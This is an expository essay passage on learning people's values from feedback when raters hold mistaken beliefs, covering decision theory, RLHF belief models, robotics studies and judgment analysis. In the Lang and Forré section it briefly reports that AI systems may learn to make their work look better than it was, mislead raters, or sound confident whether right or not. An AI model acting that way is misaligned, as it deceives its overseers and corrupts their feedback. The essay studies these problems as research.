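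Paying her to report her belief accurately doesn't solve the problem. Tsakas considers a common rule that pays more the closer her stated probability is to what happens. She would do best by saying 90%, because she wants the larger payment if her husband recovers. Savage's assumption is most plausible for events that people don't care about. Raters who judge medical advice may care a lot about whether a treatment works. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) lists medical decisions, insurance and legal judgments among the cases where utility depends on the state.

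Some theorists have replied that the true belief doesn't matter, since every version predicts the same bets. Tsakas answers that we often want beliefs for purposes other than predicting bets. The husband's employer might extend his contract only if the chance of recovery is above 80%, and would make a bad decision by relying on the 90% figure. Correcting a label is another such purpose, because it requires us to replace the belief, and we can't calculate the effect without knowing what the belief was and how much weight it had.

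Savage admitted the problem was serious, but told Aumann he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Economists have since proposed several ways to get more information. Edi Karni and colleagues ask which options people would choose if the probabilities were given to them. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) also uses hypothetical choices, and shows that they separate belief from a utility that varies with the state if they satisfy a certain consistency condition. Drèze studied cases where people can influence what happens, and Jay Lu studied how choices change when people receive new information.

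Tsakas's own method is to ask the wife about something in which she has no stake. Suppose her husband joins a drug trial and has a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which group he was in, so her bets about the group reveal what she believes. Say she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery from 10% to 30%. She would then put the chance that he got the placebo at 25% if he recovers and about 56% if he doesn't. The economist knows that the overall chance of a placebo is 50%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, her two figures average 50% only if she puts the overall chance of recovery at 20%. The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is therefore 0.25 × 0.20, or 5%. Dividing by the 50% chance of a placebo gives 10%, her unstated belief about his chance of recovery without the drug.

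This requires her to reason consistently about conditional probabilities and not to mind the drug's side effects. Economists haven't agreed on a standard solution, and *Belief identification by proxy* still describes the problem as open. *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (2026) takes up Karni's argument that Savage's postulates allow utility to depend on the state, and constructs a setting where beliefs and tastes generally can't be separated unless the probabilities are supplied from outside.

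### How a change in belief reveals a value

As Tsakas notes, the main solutions in decision theory all rely on the person's beliefs changing at some point. The medicine example shows why this helps. Suppose that rater 1 says the medicine saves 3 days. The project shows him good evidence that it saves 0.5, he accepts this, and his score falls from 2 to −0.5. Then

value of a day = change in score / change in believed days = 2.5 / 2.5 = 1

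The penalty for side effects cancels out because it is the same before and after. But the calculation requires both beliefs, because with only the later one, a value of 2 points a day and a penalty of 1.5 would also give a score of −0.5.

The same evidence wouldn't change rater 2's score, because she already believed it, so the project couldn't use it to learn her values. But if the project trusted her statement that the medicine saves half a day, and knew that the side effects lowered her score by 1 point, it could add that point back to her score of 2 and divide by 0.5, which gives 6.

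The calculation can go wrong if the rater only partly accepts the evidence. Suppose rater 1 is told 0.5 days but lowers his estimate only to 1.5. His score falls by 1.5 points, to 0.5. If the project assumed he had accepted the full correction, it would divide 1.5 by 2.5 and conclude that he values a day at only 0.6 points. The correction might also change another belief. Suppose he accepts the 0.5-day figure, but the news makes him suspicious of the medicine and his penalty for side effects rises from 1 point to 1.5. His score would fall by 3 points, to −1, and the project would divide 3 by 2.5 and estimate that he values a day at 1.2 points.

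Nobody observes the scores directly either, so the project has to estimate them from how often people choose the medicine. With 100 independent labels before the correction and 100 after, the margin of error on a true value of 1 would run from about 0.7 to 1.3. One person can't usefully answer the same question 200 times, so the project would have to group raters and assume that they share beliefs and values. Experiments that correct people's beliefs can supply such data, but they face all of these problems.

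### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

Before the current interest in chatbot labels, robotics researchers developed algorithms for people who misunderstand how a machine works. Each algorithm avoids the no-free-lunch result by adding an assumption.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that the learner already knows what the person wants on some training tasks, and that the person acts almost optimally given their own beliefs about how actions affect the world. If someone trying to reach a door keeps steering too far left, the learner can then attribute this to a mistaken belief about the steering. The algorithm looks for the beliefs that make the person's recorded actions most probable, then uses them to infer what the person wants on new tasks.

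Knowing the goal of one task isn't enough to recover a person's beliefs, because the learner could explain anything the person did by supposing that they expected every action to take them straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, so that one set of beliefs has to explain them all. They also try restricting the believed result of an action to something the machine could actually do. Their algorithm can in principle run without known goals, but they report that this usually makes the true beliefs too hard to learn. In a simulated grid world, a method that estimated goals and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

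They also tested the algorithm on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. From their play, the algorithm learned a version of the game that ran more slowly than the real one. The researchers then had a program replace each command with the one that would do what the player seemed to expect. Players crashed significantly less often and landed successfully more often. Their average rating of whether their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale.

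The result suggests that the learned beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. Reddy and colleagues point out that people might understand the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full version is too demanding. The assistance also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which may have made the game easier regardless of what the players believed.

A labelling project could set the raters' goal in its instructions for some tasks. It could tell them to ignore side effects and choose whatever would end the illness soonest, then ask them to compare the medicine with treatments whose benefits they already know. Rater 1 would prefer the medicine to a treatment that saves 2 days but not to one that saves 4. Rater 2 would prefer the other treatment both times. These choices would narrow down the raters' beliefs, and their ordinary labels would then narrow down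 their values. But this works only if raters can set their other concerns aside.

### Estimating goals and beliefs together

Often the learner doesn't know the person's goals on any task. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. It sensibly skips the hardwood living room, but the owner doesn't know about the problem, so he gives it a low rating. A learner that assumes he knows could conclude that he dislikes sensible behaviour.

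Their algorithm estimates the owner's goals and his beliefs about the robot together from his ratings. To make this possible, they assume that the owner works out what the robot should do, given his goals and what he believes it can do, and rates the robot by how closely it follows that plan. The predicted rating is based on the geometric mean of the probabilities that the plan gives to the robot's actions. For example, if two actions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the mean is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, so the predicted rating on a 10-point scale is 6. The algorithm starts with prior probabilities for different goals and beliefs and updates them as ratings come in.

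Gong and Zhang tested this on a simulated 7 × 7 grid with one location to reach and one to avoid. Some of the simulated raters thought the robot's "up" and "down" commands were reversed. The researchers also ran a study with real users, changing the robot's appearance to give them false impressions of its abilities. They report that their method recovered the true preferences, while methods that assumed people's beliefs were correct sometimes learned the opposite of what people wanted.

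In a grid, a rater who confuses up with down will make related mistakes in many places, which gives the learner many chances to detect the inconsistency. The medicine labels have no such pattern, so the learner's prior probabilities would determine its answer. If its prior were that most people value a day at about 1 point, it would attribute rater 2's label to a false belief that she doesn't hold and "correct" it to −0.5.

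### Showing people what happened

A third approach uses comparisons in which people can see some of the consequences. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider someone who compares short clips of a robot's behaviour. They assume that the person scores a clip by adding up the rewards within it and then adding what they expect to happen afterwards:

score of a clip = rewards seen in the clip + expected rewards after it ends

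Suppose someone wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly, and sees one clip of it moving to the left edge of a grid. If they believe moving off the left edge will bring the robot back on the right, close to the treasure, they will like the clip even if that belief is false. An earlier model, by Knox and colleagues, compares each move with the best one available and assumes the person knows how the grid works. A learner using that model would infer that the person values going left for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy's model can attribute the preference to what the person expected to happen after the clip.

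They prove that a learner can recover the person's goals under two assumptions. The first is that a reward function captures the person's preferences about complete futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the futures they imagine following it, and that they imagine all these futures using the same picture of how the world works, in which no clip's effects last forever. If the learner then finds rewards and expectations that together fit all of the person's preferences between clips, the rewards will rank complete futures as the person would, even if the expectations are wrong. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the second assumption excludes most planners.

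Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people with the same goal on a 5 × 5 grid, one of whom falsely believed that the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The learner recovered the same rewards from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons from each to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when expectations about the future were stronger, and faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the expectations then cancelled out.

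A chatbot's answer about a medicine is like a clip that stops before the outcome. Rater 1's approval depends entirely on what he expects to follow, so his labels on the text alone can't reveal his values in this way. The project could instead ask him to compare outcomes, such as 6.5 days of illness with the side effects and 7 days without them, which he can do without any belief about what the medicine does. He would choose the shorter illness 38% of the time, and rater 2 would choose it 88% of the time. These are the corrected labels from the original example, and the project would get them without finding out what either rater believed.

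This depends on raters taking the description as complete and being able to imagine what it would be like. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that assuming people's goals depend only on what they can observe is a strong assumption, and they don't deal with people who see only part of what happened. Their method can also fail if people judge clips differently from how it assumes. If people compare each move with the one they mistakenly believe is best, as in Knox and colleagues' model, none of the models that Marklund and Van Roy examine recovers the true goals.

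### When the added assumption is wrong

Each of these methods can produce a confident error if its assumption is false. One response is to learn how people deviate from rationality instead of assuming a fixed model of their behavior. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found in simulations that learning generally worked better. But in some cases without random error, assuming that the person acted perfectly worked better. The researchers suggest that this is because someone who eventually reaches the best location has shown the learner where it is, even if the route was strange.

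*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives more encouraging results for small mistakes. In its simulations, people underestimated how often a move would go astray, without the learner knowing it. The error in the inferred goals was small when the assumed person and the real one behaved similarly. The assumption that rater 1 knows the truth about the medicine doesn't meet this condition. With his real value of 1 point a day, it predicts that he will choose the medicine 38% of the time, but he chooses it 88% of the time. A project can calculate that gap only if it already knows how much he values a day.

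Work has continued in both robotics and RLHF. Lang and Forré's 2025 paper gives the learner a belief model, an explicit account of what the person thought was true when giving feedback. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a related problem, where the learner can't see the environment's full state and must estimate it with an imperfect model. The beliefs here are estimates of that state, not a rater's opinions about a medicine. The paper proves a limit on how far the learned rewards can be from the true ones. Part of that limit shrinks as people provide more comparisons, but another part is proportional to the error in the beliefs.

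## What changes when the learner models what the rater believed?

If a learner knew that rater 1 expected the medicine to save 3 days, it could infer from his score that he values a day at 1 point. The general impossibility result doesn't rule this out, because the learner already knows the rater's belief instead of having to infer it. Lang and Forré extend the calculation to raters who hold many beliefs at once, and determine what the learner still couldn't know.

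### Crediting what the rater thought had happened

Lang and Forré call the rater's score, which adds up believed amounts times weights, the feedback. They call what the behaviour is really worth by the rater's own values the true return. It uses the same weights with the actual amounts:

true return = sum over features of (actual amount × weight)

A learner that knows the amounts the rater believed can therefore infer the weights from the feedback, then multiply them by the actual amounts.

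In the robot-hand experiment, suppose a rater gives 10 points for grasping the ball and nothing for hovering in front of it. If she mistakes a hovering hand for a grasp, an ordinary learner assigns the 10 points to hovering. A learner with an accurate model of her belief assigns them to grasping, and can train the robot to grasp the ball even though the hand she rated only hovered.

Raters can make such mistakes for reasons other than camera angles. A rater might read every line of a long mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. Lang and Forré also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which language models misled people who had too little time or expertise to check the models' answers and computer programs. These people overestimated how well the models had done.

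This work builds on a 2024 paper by Lang and colleagues about raters who see only part of what an AI does. They considered a reward model that learns from such raters but has access to everything, and found that the AI might learn to make its work look better than it was, or to impress the rater at the expense of the task. They represented a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events. If an AI chooses among 5 actions 10 times, there are almost 10 million sequences, and nobody has an opinion about each of them. Lang and Forré think it is more realistic that people believe in a few general features, such as "the ball was grasped", so their belief model needs only an amount for each feature.

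The learner has to know the list of features, how much of each is present, how much of each the rater believes is present, and any restrictions on the weights. Only the weights are unknown. Lang and Forré also assume in their main analysis that raters can state their feedback as a number, although most real labels are comparisons.

How useful a belief model is depends on its features. Lang and Forré point out that a model whose only feature is "goodness" would fit any rater perfectly but be useless, because the learner would already have to know how good everything is to fill in the actual amounts. A feature such as "harmful" has a milder version of the same problem, because deciding how much harm there actually is takes a value judgment.

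### What the feedback still leaves open

Even a learner that knows exactly what the rater believed may be unable to find the weights. Suppose two sets of weights, *w* and *v*, both fit all of the feedback. Then for every behaviour the rater scored,

sum of (believed amount × (*v* − *w*)) = 0

The two sets of weights may still disagree about the true return of a behaviour, and the size of the disagreement is

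sum of (actual amount × (*v* − *w*))

Lang and Forré call the set of these possible disagreements the ambiguity. It vanishes when every change to the weights that preserves the feedback also preserves the true return of every possible behaviour.

Suppose the rater in the robot-hand case mistakes every hovering hand for a grasp. The amount of hovering she believes she sees is then always zero, so the learner could raise the weight of hovering from 0 to 50 and still fit all her feedback. It would then rank hovering above grasping. Adding one video shot from the side can fix this. In that video, she sees that the hand is empty and gives it 0 points, so hovering must be worth 0.

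Lang and Forré give a similar example with computer code. A rater looks at four pieces of code and misses the only security hole. The learner can't rule out that she likes security holes, so it might reward them. If she also sees a fifth piece and notices the hole in it, the learner can rule that out, even though she still misses the first hole. Raters don't have to understand everything they judge, as long as they notice each kind of problem at least some of the time.

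#### Two features that always rise together

The ambiguity can also involve features that the rater notices every time. For example, a rater might take a confident tone as proof of accuracy. She gives 3 points for each unit of accuracy and 1 point for each unit of confidence. If an answer has 1 unit of confidence, she believes it also has 1 unit of accuracy and gives it 3 + 1 = 4 points. If it has 2 units of confidence, she believes it has 2 units of accuracy and gives it 6 + 2 = 8 points.

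The learner knows all her beliefs, but it can only conclude that the two weights add up to 4. Her feedback is always 4 times the confidence of the answer, so more answers of this kind wouldn't help. These three sets of weights fit equally well:

| Weight of accuracy | Weight of confidence | Feedback on the two answers | True return of a confident, wrong answer | True return of a hesitant, accurate answer |
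|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 and 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 and 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 and 8 | 8 | 0 |

The confident, wrong answer has 2 units of confidence and no accuracy, and the hesitant one has the reverse. A learner that picked the last row would train a chatbot to sound confident whether or not it was right.

The project could show her a confident, wrong answer on a subject she knows well. She sees the mistake and gives the answer 2 points for its 2 units of confidence, so confidence is worth 1 point a unit, which leaves 3 of the total of 4 for accuracy. Outside knowledge about her values would also help. If the project already knew that she cares three times as much about accuracy as about confidence, the total would be enough to find both weights.

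In general, the ambiguity disappears if the learner can produce the actual amounts for every possible behaviour by scaling, adding and subtracting the lists of believed amounts for behaviours the rater scored. For example, the hesitant answer's actual amounts, (2, 0), are twice the first answer's believed amounts, (1, 1), minus those of the answer whose mistake she noticed, (0, 2). Doing the same to her scores gives 2 × 4 − 2 = 6, the hesitant answer's true return. Lang and Forré prove that this condition is always sufficient, and that it is also necessary if the learner knows nothing about the weights in advance.

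When the condition holds, the learner may need very little feedback. In another of their examples, a child called Alice scores four stories:

| Story | Features | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit of rule-breaking, 1 of moral lessons | −3 |
| 2 | 1 unit of non-linear storytelling, 1 of moral lessons | 1 |
| 3 | 1 unit of scariness, 1 of moral lessons | 0 |
| 4 | 3 units of non-linear storytelling, 2 of moral lessons | 4 |

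Stories 2 and 4 together imply that non-linear storytelling is worth 2 points and moral lessons are worth −1. The other two scores then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. The example assumes that Alice's scores contain no random error, so a real project would need more scores.

### When nobody knows the rater's exact beliefs

No one could list every feature a rater cares about, so Lang and Forré ask when a different belief model could stand in for the rater's real one. They say one belief model covers another if it can match every pair of feedback and true return that the other can produce. If the covering model also has no ambiguity, any weights that fit the feedback will give the correct true return, even if the features aren't the ones the rater had in mind.

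For instance, a rater might think of a medicine's side effects as a single feature, "discomfort", while the learner tracks nausea and headaches separately. Suppose discomfort is nausea plus headaches, both in what actually happens and in what the rater expects. The learner's model then covers the rater's, because giving nausea and headaches each the weight that the rater gives discomfort reproduces all of her scores. In general, each of the rater's features has to be a weighted sum of the learner's features, with the same weights for actual and believed amounts.

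A more flexible model has at least as much ambiguity as the one it covers. If the rater's estimates of nausea and headaches always rose together, the learner couldn't separate their weights unless the weights were known to be equal. Lang and Forré show this with a robot hand that presses a button on a 2 × 2 grid. The rater sees the grid from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one. If the learner allows any reward function, it can't rule out that the rater likes a press in one position and dislikes it in the mirror image. Assuming that people don't care which way up the scene is removes this ambiguity.

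#### A proposal to use foundation models

Lang and Forré suggest building covering belief models from foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data. Such a model turns its input into a long list of internal numbers. Earlier research found that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of these numbers, as covering requires. The proposal has three steps:

1. Give a foundation model what the rater saw, and get it to represent what the rater believed.
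2. Learn a set of weights that predicts the rater's feedback from the model's internal numbers.
3. Give a capable foundation model everything that really happened, and apply the same weights to its internal numbers.

The first step is the hardest, because the model has to reproduce the rater's misunderstandings. If the rater lacked information, such as the view from the side, the developer could hide the same information from the model. If the rater saw everything but didn't understand it, the developer might instruct the model to "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator", or train it further to imitate one. The developer could also use a version of the model from partway through its training, hoping that its gaps in understanding resemble the rater's.

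Lang and Forré did not test any of this, and call the first step the most speculative. An instruction to think like a person may change what the model writes without changing its internal numbers. Researchers can sometimes tell from these numbers whether a statement is true, even when the model's output is false. An earlier version of the model might also have different blind spots from a person. The third step needs a model that is right where the rater was wrong, which is hard to achieve when the question is whether a difficult proof is correct.

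Comparison labels give only differences in feedback, so the learner can recover the feedback only up to an added constant. This would be harmless if the internal numbers had the same total for every input, but they usually don't, so the learner is no longer guaranteed to recover the true return correctly.

### Beliefs about what the AI can do

A rater can understand everything in a video and still misjudge what the AI would do next. Dandekar and colleagues study raters' beliefs about what the AI would do. In their example, one video shows a car taking a short road along the edge of a cliff, and another shows it taking a long road well away from the cliff. The short road is better for a car that always drives perfectly, but the long road is better if training on the rater's labels will produce a car that sometimes swerves, even though the car in the video drove the short one safely.

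In the model by Knox and colleagues, people compare each move with perfect play. Dandekar and colleagues replace the perfect player with the agent that the rater imagines:

score of a clip = sum over moves of (γ^t × advantage of the move for the imagined agent)

The advantage is how much better the move is than what the imagined agent would usually do in that situation, given how well the rater expects the agent to act afterwards. The number *t* counts moves from the start of the clip. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later moves less weight. The difference between the two scores, multiplied by a constant for how consistently the rater chooses, goes into the Bradley–Terry formula.

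Suppose a risky move either wins or loses 1 point, and a safe move is worth 0. A rater who expects the agent to lose 10% of the time scores the risky move at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and prefers it. If the trained agent loses 70% of the time, the move is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Both calculations use the same values, so the rater is wrong only about how often the agent loses.

#### How much a wrong belief can cost

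Dandekar and colleagues compare the rater's beliefs with an ideal set, defined as beliefs whose labels would produce the best agent that training could get from those pairs of clips. They call the gap between the rater's value for an action and the ideal value δ. If the rater is wrong about one action in one situation, the trained agent's expected total reward falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

The gap, δ, matters only if it makes the wrong action look best. This can happen only when the right action is better by less than δ, so each wrong choice loses at most δ. In the worst case, the agent faces the same situation at every step. With a gap of 2 points and a discount factor of 0.9, the total loss is then at most 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + …, or 20 points. The paper also proves a tighter bound that depends on how often the agent is in that situation. If the situation takes up 5% of the agent's discounted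 time, the loss is at most 1 point.

The proof assumes clips of a single move, raters who never choose at random, and an agent that follows every label and learns each situation separately. A separate result allows for random choices, but the limit then also depends on how much the actions in that situation differ in value. Neither covers neural networks, where a wrong label about one situation can change behaviour in others, so the formula is at best a rough guide for a chatbot.

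Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea with simulated raters and an agent on a 7 × 7 grid. The agent earned 200 points for reaching the goal and lost 200 for falling off a cliff. It made a fixed share of its moves at random. The simulated raters had their own belief about that share and gave labels that would suit an agent for which it was true. The table shows the average return after training.

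| Random moves the raters expected | Agent with 0% random moves | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In three of the four columns, the agent did best when the raters' belief was correct. Raters who expected perfect control led the clumsier agents to walk too close to the cliffs. But in the other column, an agent with 10% random moves earned 3.11 when the raters thought it made none and 1.47 when they were right. The margins of error were under 0.2, so this difference is unlikely to be chance. In every column, agents also did worse when raters expected 10% random moves than when they expected none, even where 10% was closer to the truth. The results therefore don't get steadily worse as the belief gets further from the truth.

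The exception doesn't contradict the theorem, which defines the ideal beliefs by the agent they produce, not by whether they match the true share of random moves. But it does show that correcting raters' false beliefs can conflict with training the best agent, since on this grid the labels of correctly informed raters sometimes trained a worse one. A developer who wanted the best agent might prefer raters to stay slightly overconfident about the agent.

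### Do people's beliefs about the AI change their labels?

Dandekar and colleagues tried to change such beliefs in their driving study. They randomly assigned participants to see a video of the car driving well, a video of it crashing, or neither (the control group). Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. In one pair, one car overtook a slow driver on a single-lane road while the other waited behind.

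Quality checks and random removals to make the groups equal left 46 people in each. The researchers kept only the answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, and averaged them for each person. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious.

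Neither group differed detectably from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash and 0.847 for the good driving), so we can't tell from the study whether the crash made people more cautious, the good driving made them less so, or both. Keeping only confident answers may also have affected the comparison. The researchers considered unsure answers a sign of inattention, which is plausible for paid online participants. But a video of a crash might also leave people unsure what to think of the car, and discarding unsure answers would then have excluded some of the people the video affected most.

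To check that the videos changed beliefs, the researchers asked both groups that watched a video which skills the car should learn, and had GPT-4 rate the answers for safety from 1 to 10. The group that saw the crash got lower ratings. This supports their explanation, but the study assumed that people's values stayed the same without measuring them. Watching a crash might make someone care more about safety for the next half hour without changing how well they think the car drives. That person would also list more safety skills and choose the slower car. If that happened, a learner that attributed the whole shift to beliefs would correct part of the participants' values.

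#### Informing raters without steering them

Dandekar and colleagues recommend that developers tell raters about an agent's known limitations and show them examples of its current behaviour, updating these as training continues. The rater would see the same kind of screen if the developer were being manipulative, so they distinguish the two by whether the examples are representative. Unfiltered samples calibrate the rater's beliefs, while hiding failures to get more favourable labels is manipulation.

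By this standard, the study's videos did not count as calibration. One group saw only good driving and the other saw only a crash, so at least one group got a misleading picture of the car. That was reasonable in an experiment on whether beliefs matter, but it leaves open whether representative examples would improve labels. If a car crashes once in 1,000 trips, a fair sample of 10 videos will usually contain no crash, and a rater who does see a crash may greatly overestimate the risk. The developer may also need to tell raters how often the car crashes.

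Informing raters before they label also avoids the need to model their false beliefs afterwards. This may be fairly easy for beliefs about a chatbot's abilities. A rater who would reject an answer because she thinks the chatbot is bad at arithmetic could look at its results on 100 sums before she starts. Informing raters doesn't help with labels they have already given.

### When the belief model is wrong

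All of these methods depend on an accurate account of what the rater believed. In the medicine example, the learner divides the score before side effects, 3 points, by its estimate of how many days the rater expected. If that estimate is 2 days for rater 1, the learner calculates that he values a day at 1.5 points and would choose the medicine 44% of the time once his belief is corrected. If the estimate is 4 days, the result is 35%. The right answer is 38%, so moderate errors about the beliefs of someone who really is misinformed make the result only moderately wrong.

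It is worse to attribute a false belief to someone who doesn't hold it, such as rater 2, because the correction then removes real values. A learner that assigned the average belief to every rater would make a version of this error. The average of 3 days and half a day is 1.75 days, and the learner would estimate that both raters, once corrected, would choose the medicine 46% of the time. The correct figures are 38% and 88%. A foundation model that imitates a "typical" evaluator might also assign everyone the average belief, because it has no way to identify which raters are typical.

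More labels don't correct a wrong belief model. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* proves an upper bound on the error in the learned rewards. The bound has three parts, and only one shrinks as the number of comparisons N grows, in proportion to 1/√N. Of the other two, one comes from the belief error, which is the learner's mistakes about the hidden state, and the other comes from a small adjustment that keeps the calculation stable when the comparisons are too similar.

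With the paper's adjustment, the sum of the two remaining parts grows in proportion to the square root of the belief error, so halving that sum requires the learner to cut its belief error to a quarter. Collecting more comparisons helps little once their number, N, is large compared with 1 divided by the belief error, so more accurate beliefs also make it worthwhile to collect more labels.

The belief error can build up over a long interaction because each estimate relies on the previous one. The paper proves that the error stays bounded if the hidden state changes randomly enough, and the observations are noisy enough, for old mistakes to fade. If each step adds an expected error of at most 0.01 and carries over at most 80% of the existing error, the expected total never exceeds 0.01 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.05.

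These results are upper limits, tested only in simulations. One of the constants grows exponentially with the length of the interaction, so the formula is a better guide to how the error scales than to how large it is. The paper also assumes that the labels follow the correct beliefs and only the learner is mistaken, which is the reverse of rater 1's situation. The final stage of the proof may still apply to him, because it requires only that the beliefs the learner uses are close to the beliefs the labels follow, even if the latter are false. The paper doesn't consider that case, and Lang and Forré leave a theory of approximately correct belief models to future work.

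A learner can sometimes detect that its belief model is wrong. Alice's four scores determine her four weights, so her score for a fifth story can test the model. If the story contains 1 unit of moral lessons and nothing else, she should give it −1. If she gives it 2, no set of weights fits all five scores. The project should ask her again in case she made a slip. If she didn't, the learner is wrong about what she noticed, which features she cares about, or how she combines them.

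But some errors pass every test of this kind. If the learner overestimates the scariness Alice perceives by a factor of two in every story, it will halve the weight of scariness and still predict all her scores. It will then undervalue scary stories whenever it uses the actual amounts of scariness. Rater 1's overestimate is equally hard to detect if he makes it for every medicine. The methods also assume that a rater's beliefs don't depend on his values, which is false for someone who believes a medicine works because he wants it to. Finding such errors requires evidence about raters' beliefs from a source other than the labels.

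## How can people be asked for facts and values separately?

It's often impossible to tell from labels alone what a rater believed, so researchers who want to know have to ask. Psychologists and economists developed ways to do this long before chatbots existed. One of the best-known early attempts came from a dispute about police bullets.

### The Denver police ammunition dispute

In 1974 the Denver police decided to change their handgun ammunition because they thought their round-nosed bullets didn't reliably stop a wounded person from firing back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. He claimed it flattened on impact, which made it better at stopping people and less likely to ricochet. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that it was an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet that caused worse injuries. Both sides appealed to ballistics experts for support.

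*Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976), by the psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman, describes how they dealt with the dispute. Hammond and Adelman thought that people were confusing what a bullet should accomplish with what particular bullets do, according to Dhami and Mumpower's *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (2018). Because everyone argued for or against specific bullets, policy makers were acting as unqualified ballistics experts and ballistics experts as poor policy makers.

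Hammond and Adelman first found that policy makers cared about three things in a bullet: how well it stopped someone, how likely it was to cause serious injury, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each of these. Hammond and Adelman combined the ratings, weighting the three equally. They recommended a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. The police and the city council accepted the bullet, and the police began using it.

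Equal weights are still a value judgment, and someone who cared mainly about officers' safety would have chosen different ones. But the recommended bullet was better than the old one on all three dimensions, so replacing it made sense whatever the weights were. The weights could affect only the choice among the new bullets. The medicine example is harder because the medicine saves time but has side effects, and the better choice depends on how much each matters.

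The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders also rose and fell almost together. If two of three equally weighted dimensions measure nearly the same thing, it counts about twice as much as the third dimension. A labelling form that averages "accurate", "reliable" and "polite" would have the same problem.

Adelman later argued that policy makers should be responsible for value judgments and technical experts for factual ones. In the medicine example, a pharmacologist would supply the fact that the medicine saves half a day, and each rater would supply the value of a day. The project could then combine the two to get the corrected labels, without needing to know what either rater believed about the medicine. But people can't always say how much a day is worth to them.

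### Inferring weights from verdicts

Hammond also pioneered what is now called judgment analysis, a way to estimate people's weights without asking for them. The researcher gives a person descriptions of many cases that differ in known ways and records the person's verdict on each. A regression then finds the weights on the cases' features that best predict the verdicts.

For example, a project could ask rater 1 to score four imaginary treatments, where 0 means no better than waiting. Any side effects are those of the real medicine.

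| Days saved | Side effects | Rater 1's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1.2 |
| 3 | No | 2.9 |
| 1 | Yes | −0.1 |
| 3 | Yes | 2.0 |

His average score is 0.55 for the treatments that save 1 day and 2.45 for those that save 3. The 2 extra days add 1.9 points, so the regression estimates that he values each day at 0.95 points. Side effects lower his average from 2.05 to 0.95, so their estimated penalty is 1.1 points. Both estimates are close to his real weights of 1, and more cases would usually bring them closer.

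This works because the descriptions tell him how many days each treatment saves. If the project instead analysed his verdicts on real chatbot answers, using "recommends the medicine" as a feature, that feature would get a weight of 2. This weight combines his false belief with his values, so the project would still not have separated them.

Regression weights can reflect mistaken beliefs rather than values. In one of the first studies of this kind, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to inkblots. A regression fitted to each clinician's estimates for half of the patients predicted that clinician's estimates for the other half well, with a median correlation of 0.85. But the clinicians' estimates had a median correlation of only 0.47 with the patients' IQ scores. The weights represented beliefs about which responses indicate intelligence, and some clinicians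 were relying on responses that didn't, so the regressions reproduced their mistakes.

Judgment analysis usually takes many cases per person. In Dhami and Ayton's study of bail decisions, 81 British judges each decided 41 hypothetical cases that varied in features such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community. Seven of the cases were repeats to measure how consistent the judges were, and the researchers set aside another seven to test their models. That left 27 cases for estimating the weights of nine features. A labelling project could use fewer cases if it chose features carefully, since Dhami and Mumpower report, based on regressions, that people typically use about three.

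If the treatments that save the most days also have the worst side effects, as may be true of real medicines, the regression can't easily separate the two weights. The project can break this correlation by inventing a powerful treatment with no side effects, but raters may not take it seriously. Hammond wanted cases to resemble the situations people face, although he and his colleagues recognised that this made the weights harder to separate.

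A good fit also doesn't prove that people add up weighted features in their heads. Other researchers have successfully predicted people's judgments with much simpler rules, some using only one feature, and Hammond later admitted that he had overemphasised regression. For example, if a rater rejects any treatment with side effects, a weighted sum would wrongly predict that enough days saved would change her mind.

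### Asking for a probability

Economists have mostly taken the opposite approach, measuring people's beliefs and combining them with real choices to work out what people value. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) explains why with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as evidence that they care about fairness.

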